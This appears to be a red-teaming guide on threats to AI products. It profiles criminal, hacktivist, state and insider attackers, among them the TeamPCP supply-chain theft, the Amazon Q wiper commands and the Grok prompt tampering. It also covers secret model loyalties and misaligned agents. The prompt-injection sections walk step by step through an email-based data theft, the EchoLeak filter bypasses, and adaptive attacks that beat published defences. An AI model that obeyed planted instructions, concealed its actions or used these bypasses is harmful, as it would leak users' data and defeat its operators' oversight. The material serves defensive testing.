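| TTPs | Stolen logins, automatic mail forwarding, models on victims' cloud accounts (observed) | Fake job approaches, altered settings files, misleading token names (observed) |
| Tolerance of being caught | Low; the group worked quietly for a long time (inferred) | Low inside the network, where it disguised its tokens (inferred) |

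Neither operation clearly needed more than RAND's level 3, except perhaps in how long it lasted. An analyst may want to rate a state higher, and the state probably could do more. But if the red team gives UNC6508 a stock of secret software flaws, the profile should mark that capability as assumed.

### Criminals and the TeamPCP case

Some lists of attackers include states, hacktivists and insiders but not criminals. Banerjee and Aarne omit criminals deliberately, arguing that altering a model is difficult and pays less than ransomware, data theft or stealing the weights. They consider one exception, in which an attacker buys shares and then biases a model that hedge funds consult to favour them. But the attacker could not be sure that funds would follow the model, would have to time the purchases, and might attract regulators' attention.

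This argument is reasonable for altering models, but it does not apply to the security of AI products in general, because a criminal can make money from an AI product without touching the model. The software around the model holds passwords and access keys, and the keys open cloud accounts that contain customer data and computing power. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google now regards AI coding tools as a primary target, and that the rush to adopt them contributed to several large supply-chain compromises in 2025 and early 2026, in which attackers tampered with software that victims got from somebody else.

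TeamPCP, which Google also tracks as UNC6780, carried out several of these attacks. In late March 2026, the group claimed responsibility for compromising several popular GitHub projects. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists the vulnerability scanner Trivy, projects of the security company Checkmarx, and the AI gateway LiteLLM among them. The first two are connected with tools that developers use to check whether their code is safe.

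TeamPCP got in through compromised packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and through malicious pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which outsiders can normally submit and maintainers accept or reject. TeamPCP used its access to insert SANDCLOCK, a credential-stealing program that ran in build environments, the automated systems that assemble and test software. These systems often hold powerful keys because they have to fetch code and publish the result. SANDCLOCK collected keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for GitHub, and TeamPCP made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups.

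Mandiant worked on numerous cases connected with the campaign, so the evidence goes well beyond the group's own boasts. The consequences for AI are less certain. Google expects that the LiteLLM compromise could expose many victims' keys to AI services. It also suggests that an intruder might use a company's internal models to find and collect sensitive documents, but does not report that TeamPCP queried a victim's model. More recently, according to ynet, the group has found a way to stop AI-based code scanners from examining its malicious files.

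Stolen AI keys have buyers. Help Net Security describes "LLM Mixers", underground shops that sell access to leading models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words). In one of Mandiant's cases, a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to send millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours, before the credentials were revoked. TeamPCP is known to supply extortion groups, but none of the reports connects it to this market.

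| Field | TeamPCP |
|---|---|
| Goal | Money from stolen credentials (observed) |
| Resources | SANDCLOCK; partners who carry out ransomware and extortion (observed). Staff and budget: empty |
| Starting access | Only what any outsider has: the ability to submit changes to public projects; compromised PyPI packages (observed) |
| Knowledge | How software projects build and publish their code (inferred). Knowledge of AI models: not needed for the March attacks |
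| TTPs | Tampering with popular packages, stealing keys from build environments, passing them to partners (observed) |
| Tolerance of being caught | High after the theft, since the group claimed the attacks publicly; lower while SANDCLOCK is collecting (inferred) |

TeamPCP can tolerate publicity because its partners already have the stolen keys when the news breaks. The company's problem is then how quickly it can identify and replace the keys that the altered package could read.

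The online shop could test this without involving its model. Suppose its assistant reaches the model through LiteLLM. The red team adds a harmless package to the shop's build system, and the package reads a decoy key that grants no access but raises an alarm when someone uses it. The team waits an hour, uses the key from an outside computer, and records how long the shop takes to notice and to replace every other key stored in the same place. The one-hour wait is an assumption, because Google does not say how quickly TeamPCP's partners act, but the rest of the exercise copies behaviour that Google observed.

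### Hacktivists

There is very little evidence of hacktivists attacking AI systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that hacktivist groups, like criminals and states, were becoming more interested in using agents for tasks such as phishing and disruption. This describes hacktivists using AI rather than attacking it, and Google gave no example. Banerjee and Aarne do not include hacktivists among their attackers. Their closest category is terrorist organisations, which they expect to attempt only crude attacks such as poisoning public data.

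Far more is known about what hacktivists do to other systems. In December 2025, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies described several pro-Russian groups in an advisory, *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*. Some of these groups flood websites with traffic until they stop responding. NoName057(16), for example, distributes a program that lets volunteers use their own computers in such attacks. Others look for internet-connected industrial equipment with weak passwords, log in, change settings and post a video. The agencies note that the groups often exaggerate the damage.

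A red team could adapt these habits to an AI product. It might flood the shop's assistant with long requests until customers can't reach it or the bill gets very high, or get it to say something offensive and publish the screenshot. Both attacks are credible, and the second takes hardly any skill. But no report shows pro-Russian groups doing either, so the scenario would be assumed, even though it is based on a real group.

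#### Amazon Q

The best documented case that looks like hacktivism against an AI product involves Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Its extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, had nearly a million installations. In July 2025 someone got altered code into the extension's public GitHub repository, and Amazon released the altered extension as version 1.84.0. The alteration was mainly written instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

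No customer is known to have lost anything, and there are two explanations for that. In *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* (2025), a person claiming to be the attacker told 404 Media that the code was defective on purpose, as a warning, and that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security and see whether the company would admit to it. Amazon Web Services wrote in its security bulletin that a syntax error had prevented the code from running. Both explanations could be true if the error was deliberate, but the attacker may also have made it by accident and later claimed it was a protest.

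The Amazon attacker used a method similar to TeamPCP's, going through a public repository and relying on the company's own release process to deliver the altered software. Amazon traced the break-in to an access token with more permissions than it needed. Judging by what the attacker told 404 Media, the aim was different. TeamPCP stole keys and sold them, whereas the Amazon attacker is not reported to have stolen anything and went to a journalist.

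#### Protest poisoning

Some opponents of AI companies try to spoil the data that models learn from. In January 2024, Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program that alters images slightly so that a model trained on them learns false associations. The team counted 250,000 downloads in five days. The researchers say they want to make training on unlicensed images expensive enough that developers pay artists for licences instead. Poison Fountain, which The Register reported on in January 2026, is more hostile. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and ask website owners to feed subtly faulty code to AI companies' web crawlers.

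A developer that gathers data from the web has reason to test its filters against both projects, because the damage to its model is the same whether or not the person who caused it was within their rights. Whether this counts as an attack is debatable, since an artist who alters her own picture and posts it on her own website hasn't broken into any system, and a developer that copies it without asking may not deserve much sympathy.

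Neither project has shown that it harmed a commercial model. The Nightshade team tested its images on models that it trained or retrained itself, which shows that the method can work in research. The number of downloads indicates interest in the tool but doesn't measure its effect on models. The evidence for Poison Fountain comes mainly from its organisers. One of them told The Register that five people were involved and that some worked at large American AI companies. If so, those members would also be insiders, though their method needs no inside access.

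| Field | The intruder at Amazon | Protest poisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Embarrass Amazon over its security (inferred from an unverified claim) | Raise the cost of unlicensed training, or damage models (stated by the organisers) |
| Resources | Possibly one person (inferred). Budget: empty | Free tools and volunteers (observed) |
| Starting access | A public repository and a badly configured token (observed) | Their own websites and pictures (observed) |
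| Knowledge | How Amazon builds its extension; how to instruct the assistant (inferred) | How developers gather training data (inferred) |
| TTPs | Altering an official release, then contacting the press (observed) | Publishing spoiled data and recruiting others (observed). Success against commercial models: empty |
| Tolerance of being caught | High for the attack, low for the person's identity (inferred) | High; the projects advertise themselves (observed) |

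### Names, fronts and wrong attributions

A government that attacks under a hacktivist group's name can deny involvement and make the attack look like popular anger. CyberAv3ngers, which defaced the screens of industrial controllers in the United States in late 2023, presented itself as a hacktivist group. The US government identified it as a persona of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and in 2024 sanctioned six of their officials. US prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had founded, funded and directed another supposed hacktivist group, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn.

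Some groups fall between full independence and pure invention. A government may merely tolerate a group, give it money, or suggest targets. The relationship can also change. According to the December 2025 advisory, administrators of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn became dissatisfied with the GRU's support and in 2024 helped start Z-Pentest, a new group outside the GRU's control. An analyst who correctly called the first group a front might have been wrong to say the same of Z-Pentest, even though the two shared some people and most methods.

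The best evidence that a group is a front for a state is a record of orders or payments, which usually emerges only in court or from an intelligence agency. Servers or malicious software shared with a known state-backed group are weaker evidence, and political sympathy and the language of the posts prove very little. Clumsiness is also poor evidence that an attacker isn't a state. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers breached North American research institutions via REDCap servers*, Google noted that UNC6508 misspelled several of its search terms, which suggests that people kept the list by hand.

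Secondhand reports also tend to drop the original source's doubts. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes a passage in which Google refers to "suspected MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE", but the newspaper's own sentence just above it refers to "North Korea's MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE". An analyst who copied the newspaper's wording would record a suspicion as a fact.

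Some attacks have not been attributed to anyone. On 29 October 2026 a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace that serves editors such as Cursor and Windsurf. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the security company Phorion found hidden code that ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The code gave the attacker a way to log in to the computer and opened a connection to the attacker's server that stayed open after the editor was closed. It also sent out the names, but not the values, of stored settings that looked like passwords or cloud keys. Cursor said that the version was available in its marketplace for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users.

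The October attacker remains unidentified. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE also used Claude Code to install a backdoor months earlier, but the resemblance is superficial. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE altered settings files inside companies it had already entered, while the October attacker tampered with a public download and accepted whichever victims installed it. The list of likely keys would be useful to a spy, a cryptocurrency thief or a criminal who sells access to others. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, described the aim as long-term interactive access, which makes a publicity stunt unlikely but leaves those three possibilities open.

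A red team can still rehearse the attack by putting a harmless altered extension on a few test computers. It can then check whether anyone notices the new login key and the outgoing connection, and whether they do so within 11 hours. Phorion based its description of the attack on the code, which works the same way no matter who wrote it.

A wrong attribution matters more for what happens after the break-in. If a red team bases a scenario on the Amazon case and treats the attacker as a protester, it will probably end the exercise when the altered version reaches users and a journalist calls. It will judge the company partly by how quickly and honestly it responds in public. But if the protester was a front for a state, the publicity might have been a distraction while somebody else kept a stolen token for later. The exercise would then have ended too soon to test whether the company could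 find the second intruder.

Conversely, a red team that mistakes a lone protester for a state-backed group may waste weeks on stealth that the real attacker wouldn't use, then report that the company can't stop a very patient opponent. The company might respond by buying expensive monitoring when it mainly needed to restrict one access token.

When the attribution is doubtful, the team can run the documented first steps of the attack once and continue in two ways. In the first, the attacker announces the break-in within a day. In the second, a team member quietly keeps one stolen credential and tries to use it after the company believes it has cleaned up. Most of the preparation serves both, so running the second takes little extra work. The report should give the results separately and mark the second continuation as assumed until there is evidence that a state was involved.

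## Insiders with access to models and data

Insiders are employees, contractors or suppliers who misuse their access, whether willingly or under pressure. An outsider who has stolen an employee's password must avoid doing anything the employee would not do, but an insider already has a badge, an account and good reasons to open the files. A profile of an insider therefore can't start with how they get in.

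The profile has to record the insider's role, the permissions that come with it, and which of his actions somebody would notice. The last is the hardest to fill in, because a dishonest engineer's actions can look like normal work. Banerjee and Aarne point out that insiders also know where the monitoring has gaps. But the employer knows an insider's name and address, and the insider risks losing his job and possibly going to prison.

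Insiders differ in what they want and whom they serve:

- A thief copies something valuable, often to start a business or take to a new employer.
- A saboteur damages a model, its training or its behaviour.
- A recruited or coerced employee acts for somebody else, such as an intelligence service or a criminal gang.
- An impostor got the job under a false identity.
- An executive can override the controls that stop everybody else.

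### Theft: Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li

The insider case with the fullest court record is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer for training large models. Meanwhile, Ding discussed a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

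In the original March 2024 indictment, prosecutors alleged that Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which avoided immediate detection. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts prosecutors' further allegation that an intern used Ding's badge several times while Ding was in China, making it seem that Ding was at his office. Google found the year of uploads only in late December 2023, after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of his own company.

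In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that espionage, unlike theft, requires a connection to a foreign state. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to a government talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, months after he had uploaded those files.

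On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In opening statements at the trial, his lawyer told the jury that the documents were not trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Sanctions are a government decision rather than a court's finding, so an analyst should still record the theft as proved, subject to appeal, and leave the field for state direction empty.

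Xuechen Li was among the first group of about twenty engineers at xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, and worked on components across all of its technology. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to his personal storage, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He had just received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. Three days after the alleged copying, he resigned, having already received an offer from OpenAI.

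xAI says that its security team noticed irregularities in a routine check, according to NTD's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft*. It also says that Li admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* dates the admission to meetings on 14 and 15 August.

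On 2 September 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order against Li. He had to hand over his devices and accounts for examination, and he could not work on generative AI for a competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. The order did not decide whether he had stolen anything. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer accepted that an order would come but worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, because he also faced a criminal investigation.

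xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. In June 2026 the same judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that suit for good. According to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so. OpenAI says that Li never worked there, as Konduparty (2026) reports, although NTD's headline has him joining the company.

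Ding copied files before he resigned, and so did Li if xAI's account is right. The closer monitoring that many companies begin when an employee gives notice would therefore have started too late. xAI's complaint lists the company's precautions, including background checks, security training, disk encryption and confidentiality agreements. These may discourage theft, but they don't stop an engineer from uploading a file he is allowed to open.

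### Sabotage: ByteDance and Grok

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, announced that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied online rumours that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unharmed. The following month Chinese media reported that ByteDance had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The sabotage remains an allegation because the public account of it comes from ByteDance. The company had a motive to play down the damage, but the people spreading the rumours offered no proof of the damage they claimed.

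The Grok case concerns a prompt rather than training. On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its usual review and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

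There is good evidence of the change, since users saw its effects and xAI admitted it. xAI didn't give the person's name, rank or motive, and no court has examined the matter. The attribution to an insider is an inference from the promise about employees. "Sabotage" may be the wrong word, because the person may have wanted to spread an opinion rather than harm the product.

### Recruits and impostors

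The alleged state link in Ding's case failed in court, so the case is not an example of a spy inside an AI company. In a clearer case of recruitment, a US jury in 2022 convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about users who criticised its government. Criminals also recruit insiders. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customer data. The fraud gang that wants refunds from the online shop might likewise bribe a support agent, since even one with modest permissions may be able to approve a refund without the gang having to trick the AI assistant.

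The best-documented impostors are North Koreans who take remote IT jobs abroad under stolen or invented identities and send their wages home. An accomplice in the United States often keeps the company's laptop running in their own house so that the worker seems to be in the country. One accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, pleaded guilty and was sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme placed workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

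Chapman's case shows that the method works, but not that the workers were after AI. Two other cases are more closely linked to AI. In an indictment made public in June 2025, prosecutors alleged that a member of a similar scheme had gained access to export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. And in July 2024 KnowBe4, a security-training company, disclosed that it had hired an impostor as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, using a stolen identity and a photo altered with AI. As soon as his laptop arrived, it began to load malicious software. KnowBe4 isolated it within about 25 minutes and says that it lost no data.

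An impostor's profile should therefore list wages as the main goal and leave the field for interest in the employer's models blank. It should also record that interviews and background checks have failed to stop impostors.

### Executives and hidden loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne worry more about insiders who change a model than about those who copy it. They define sabotage as making a model perform worse, and subversion as making it serve the attacker's interests. The mildest form of subversion is a consistent political slant, which testers can find by asking political questions many times. A backdoor is harder to find because the testers don't know its trigger. The most serious form is a *secret loyalty*, which would need no trigger. The model would work out how to help the attacker in any situation and conceal that it was doing so.

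Insiders are better placed than outsiders to poison training data. An outsider can leave poisoned text on the web but can't control whether a developer collects it or filters it out. The data for post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, is mostly private. An employee who can add to it can also study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check this data less strictly than web data, though they cite no survey of what companies do.

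Banerjee and Aarne single out executives. A chief executive or chief technology officer can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Such executives could make a powerful model loyal to themselves and use it to sway policy or public debate. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. These cases support the claim that senior people sometimes deceive regulators and investors on a large scale, but none involved an AI model. They also warn about junior researchers, who handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives.

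The recorded cases cover only part of the route to a hidden loyalty. Ding's conviction shows that an engineer can take secrets for a year without anyone noticing, and the Grok case shows that somebody could alter a live product without review. Researchers have trained backdoors into models and found that some survive later safety training. The remaining step is a model that schemes for its attacker without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time of their report lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to do this, but might soon acquire them. Their judgement could become outdated with any new generation of models.

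None of the insiders described above is known to have made a model secretly serve them. The Grok change is the nearest case, and it was crude enough for the public to spot within a day. A developer of leading models still has reason to prepare, because a secret loyalty that worked would leave analysts few reports. The red team should mark the scenario as assumed and test the controls that would prevent it. For instance, it can check whether one person alone can approve a new model for release, or whether anyone compares the digital fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved one.

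### Roles and the attacks they allow

Job titles vary, so the table below goes by what a person can touch.

| Role | Attacks the role allows | Evidence | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Wrong labels, or examples that carry a trigger | Research only | A second labeller's answers; planted test items |
| Training engineer | Copying code and designs; disrupting training; poisoning post-training data | Copying: alleged (Li). Disruption: alleged (ByteDance). Poisoning: research only | Uploads to private accounts; failed or irregular training runs |
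| Prompt maintainer | Changing the assistant's instructions | Admitted by the company, culprit unknown (Grok) | Comparison with the approved prompt; users' complaints |
| Infrastructure administrator | Copying weights or system designs; replacing the model file; deleting logs | Copying designs: proved (Ding, an engineer with access to them). The rest: assumed | Large transfers; a fingerprint that does not match |
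| Supplier | Delivering poisoned data or altered software | Outsiders have compromised suppliers (TeamPCP); a disloyal supplier is assumed | Records of where data came from; tests on delivery |

If the online shop rents its model from a developer, the second row hardly matters to the shop. The prompt maintainer matters much more, because he can change the refund rules.

An AI agent that works with an employee's credentials fits the table, because its permissions determine what it could copy or change. It otherwise differs from a human insider, because background checks and the threat of prison don't affect it, and an outsider may control it through indirect prompt injection. Banerjee and Aarne treat misaligned AI agents, whose goals have come to differ from their developers' intentions, as a separate type of attacker. That seems right, though a red team can use the same test accounts and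 alarms for both types.

### Rehearsing an insider

A red team can't wait for a colleague to turn dishonest, and it shouldn't try to corrupt one. It gives a tester an insider's access and measures how long the company takes to notice what he does with it:

1. The team picks a role and creates an account with the permissions of somebody who really holds it. These should include any left over from earlier jobs, which the official description of the role may omit.
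2. The tester does ordinary work for a few weeks, because a brand-new account attracts attention that an established employee would not.
3. He carries out one harmless version of the attack, such as copying decoy files, changing a line of the prompt or adding marked examples to a dataset.
4. The team records when an alarm went off, when a person looked at it, when that person identified the account, and when somebody undid the change.
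5. If nobody reacts by the deadline, the tester repeats the act more conspicuously until somebody does.

Red teams can copy the procedure in Ding's case. The tester pastes decoy text into a notes program, saves it as PDFs and uploads a few each week to a private account. On another day, a colleague swipes the tester's badge at the office while the tester logs in from a different city. The badge and login records may each look normal alone, so the exercise shows whether anyone compares them.

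At the shop, the tester could change the assistant's greeting from "Hello" to "Good day". This change is harmless, but it has to go through the same approval process as a change to the refund limit. If it goes live without a second person's approval, the shop has the weakness that xAI reported.

Testing with poisoned training data needs more care, since a bad example in a real training run could ruin an expensive model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using a separate copy of the training system, though they admit this makes the test less realistic. In their plan, testers start with full access and full knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages in each round, which shows how much protection the defenders need to catch them. They also suggest planting known bad samples to see whether the data filters still work. An insider exercise should also check whether anyone can tell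 who added the samples.

The recorded cases give rough detection and response times for comparison. KnowBe4 isolated its impostor's laptop in about 25 minutes, and Grok's users noticed the altered prompt the same day. xAI had sent Li a demand letter within 17 days of the alleged copying. Google took about 19 months from Ding's first upload. The differences probably reflect the attacks more than the companies, because malicious software triggers alerts and the public notices a chatbot behaving strangely, while a PDF in a private account triggers no alerts and is hidden from the public.

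### Law, privacy and trust

Testers should not bribe or threaten a real employee to see whether he gives in. They can instead assume that an employee has given in and start the test with his permissions. To test whether an impostor could get hired, they can have someone apply under an invented identity, with the knowledge of the company's lawyers, but they should not use a real person's documents.

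A chief technology officer who approves a test of executives can also narrow its scope, so the board or its audit committee can commission the test instead. A tester might then send an engineer an urgent request, apparently from the chief technology officer, to skip the second approval for a model release. The company learns whether the engineer feels able to refuse.

Legal limits on monitoring employees differ between countries. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romanian courts had failed to protect the privacy of a worker whose employer had read his messages, partly because the courts never established whether the employer had warned him beforehand. In Germany, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. A company can usually tell staff that it monitors accounts and runs exercises without giving the date of each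 exercise. The tester's report can leave out the names and private messages of colleagues who happened to appear in the logs.

Nationality is a poor basis for profiling insiders. Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals, but two cases, one of them unproved, are not useful evidence about the thousands of Chinese engineers who work on AI. A company that monitors people because of their origin may also break discrimination law, and it will miss threats from everyone else. Permissions and behaviour are better reasons to monitor someone, but behaviour needs careful interpretation because an employee who copies documents may be reporting wrongdoing. US trade-secret law protects people who disclose secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

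Exercises can also damage the loyalty they are meant to protect. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy tested its staff with a fake email promising a $650 holiday bonus, and apologised after employees complained. An insider exercise can cause more resentment because it treats colleagues as suspects. Companies can reduce this resentment by publishing what they fixed and by not mentioning in performance reviews that an employee missed the signs.

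Tighter controls also have drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work on data filters among teams so that no insider understands the whole, but they concede that this slows the work, may make the filters worse, and leaves a few people with knowledge that nobody else can check. Those people would need their own insider profile.

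## Prompt injection

An outsider who can't bribe an engineer or steal a password can still email an online shop. If the shop's AI assistant follows instructions hidden in the email, the outsider can use the assistant's permissions without breaking into the shop's systems.

### Why it works

The shop's assistant receives the system prompt, the customer's email, any retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model on examples to give the system prompt priority, but no separate mechanism enforces that priority.

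Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately, and they can also reject input in the wrong format. Neither remedy works well for a model, because it has only one input channel and natural language has no fixed format to check, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*.

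Attackers exploit this by imitating the markers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in attacking AI agents. Writing text that looked like a new system prompt was among the most common strategies, and versions of it worked against every model in the contest. Other contestants imitated the model's own reasoning in passages that concluded the request was acceptable, or announced that a new session with new rules had begun.

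An assistant that could tell instructions from data would still have to decide which instructions to follow. A customer who emails a shop asking it to send an invoice to a new address is giving an instruction, and the shop wants its assistant to carry it out. The assistant has to work out which requests this customer is entitled to make. A rule to ignore every instruction in an email would stop many attacks, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing most of its useful work.

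### An injection step by step

Suppose a thief wants the home addresses of the shop's customers. The assistant can read the shop's mailbox, search the order database and send replies.

1. **Planted text.** The thief emails a complaint about a late parcel. A further paragraph, meant for the assistant, presents a search of other customers' orders as a normal part of handling complaints.
2. **Retrieval.** An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. The software puts the thief's email into the model's input, alongside the system prompt.
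3. **Changed behaviour.** The model treats the extra paragraph as part of its task.
4. **Tool call.** The assistant searches the database for recent orders. It has permission to do so, because employees often ask for such searches.
5. **Data leaving.** The assistant sends the addresses to the thief in its reply and tells the employee that it has answered a complaint.

The shop can try to stop the attack at several of these steps:

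| Defence | Where it acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering incoming text | Retrieval, before the model reads the email | The paragraph reads like office procedure, and a stricter filter would also block honest mail |
| Training the model to ignore planted instructions | Changed behaviour | The attacker finds wording unlike the training examples |
| Separated permissions | Tool call | The job needs both permissions, or the designers overlooked a route |
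| Human approval | Tool call, or just before the reply goes out | The action looks like part of the job, and the employee approves it out of habit |
| Filtering outgoing text | Data leaving | The attacker disguises the data or sends it in a form that the filter does not cover |

Human approval depends on what the employee can see. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that users tend to read only an agent's final answer, because the full record of its actions is too long and complicated to check. In one of their scenarios, a planted email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary. Few companies would ask an employee to approve marking an email as read, yet the user could miss the deadline as a result.

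Separating permissions can limit the damage even if the injection succeeds. The shop could limit the assistant's access to orders placed from the sender's email address. The thief's paragraph might still change the model's behaviour at step 3, but the search at step 4 would return only the thief's own orders. The red team would then test whether it could forge the sender's address.

A more ambitious design has the assistant plan its tool calls before it reads any outside text, so an email can't add a database search to the plan. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) left such designs out of their tests of defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that these designs suit a limited set of tasks and make an assistant noticeably less useful. The shop's assistant, for example, can't choose between looking up an order and issuing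 a refund until it has read the email. A fixed plan also doesn't stop planted text from changing the assistant's answer.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and files. The flaw, EchoLeak, has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from Aim's account and show which defence failed at each stage:

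1. **The incoming filter.** Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected prompts. The researchers worded their email as a business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. The email also told Copilot not to mention it in the answer.
2. **The link filter.** When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material. Following the planted text, it put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft removed outside links from answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
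3. **The need for a click.** A link leaks nothing until somebody clicks on it. The researchers therefore had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, which the chat window loads automatically.
4. **The list of approved sites.** The window could load images only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address passed to it, and so it carried the data to the researchers' server.

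Copilot could not send email on its own, but the data still got out. A red team that checked only whether the assistant had a tool for sending messages would have missed the leak. Red teams also need to list everything the assistant's window loads from the internet, including images and link previews.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores measure how bad an attack could be, so a red team can't use them to estimate how likely one is.

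A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. Invisible instructions in an email could make the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing data from them. The agent visited the address from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August. It also has no known victims. On MITRE's scale, both cases support a rating of "Demonstrated" rather than "Realized".

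### Attacks adapted to the defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. A low attack success rate may then mean only that the attacks are old. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of them against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's safety rules). For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

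One of their methods was an automated search. A language model proposed several versions of the planted text, the program tried them on the defended assistant, and a second model scored how close each came to succeeding. The first model then revised the most promising versions. The search ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks such as reading a calendar or sending a message, and could make up to 800 queries for each scenario.

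These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant's model. The last column gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the assistant completed with the defence on.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of adapted attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
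| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |

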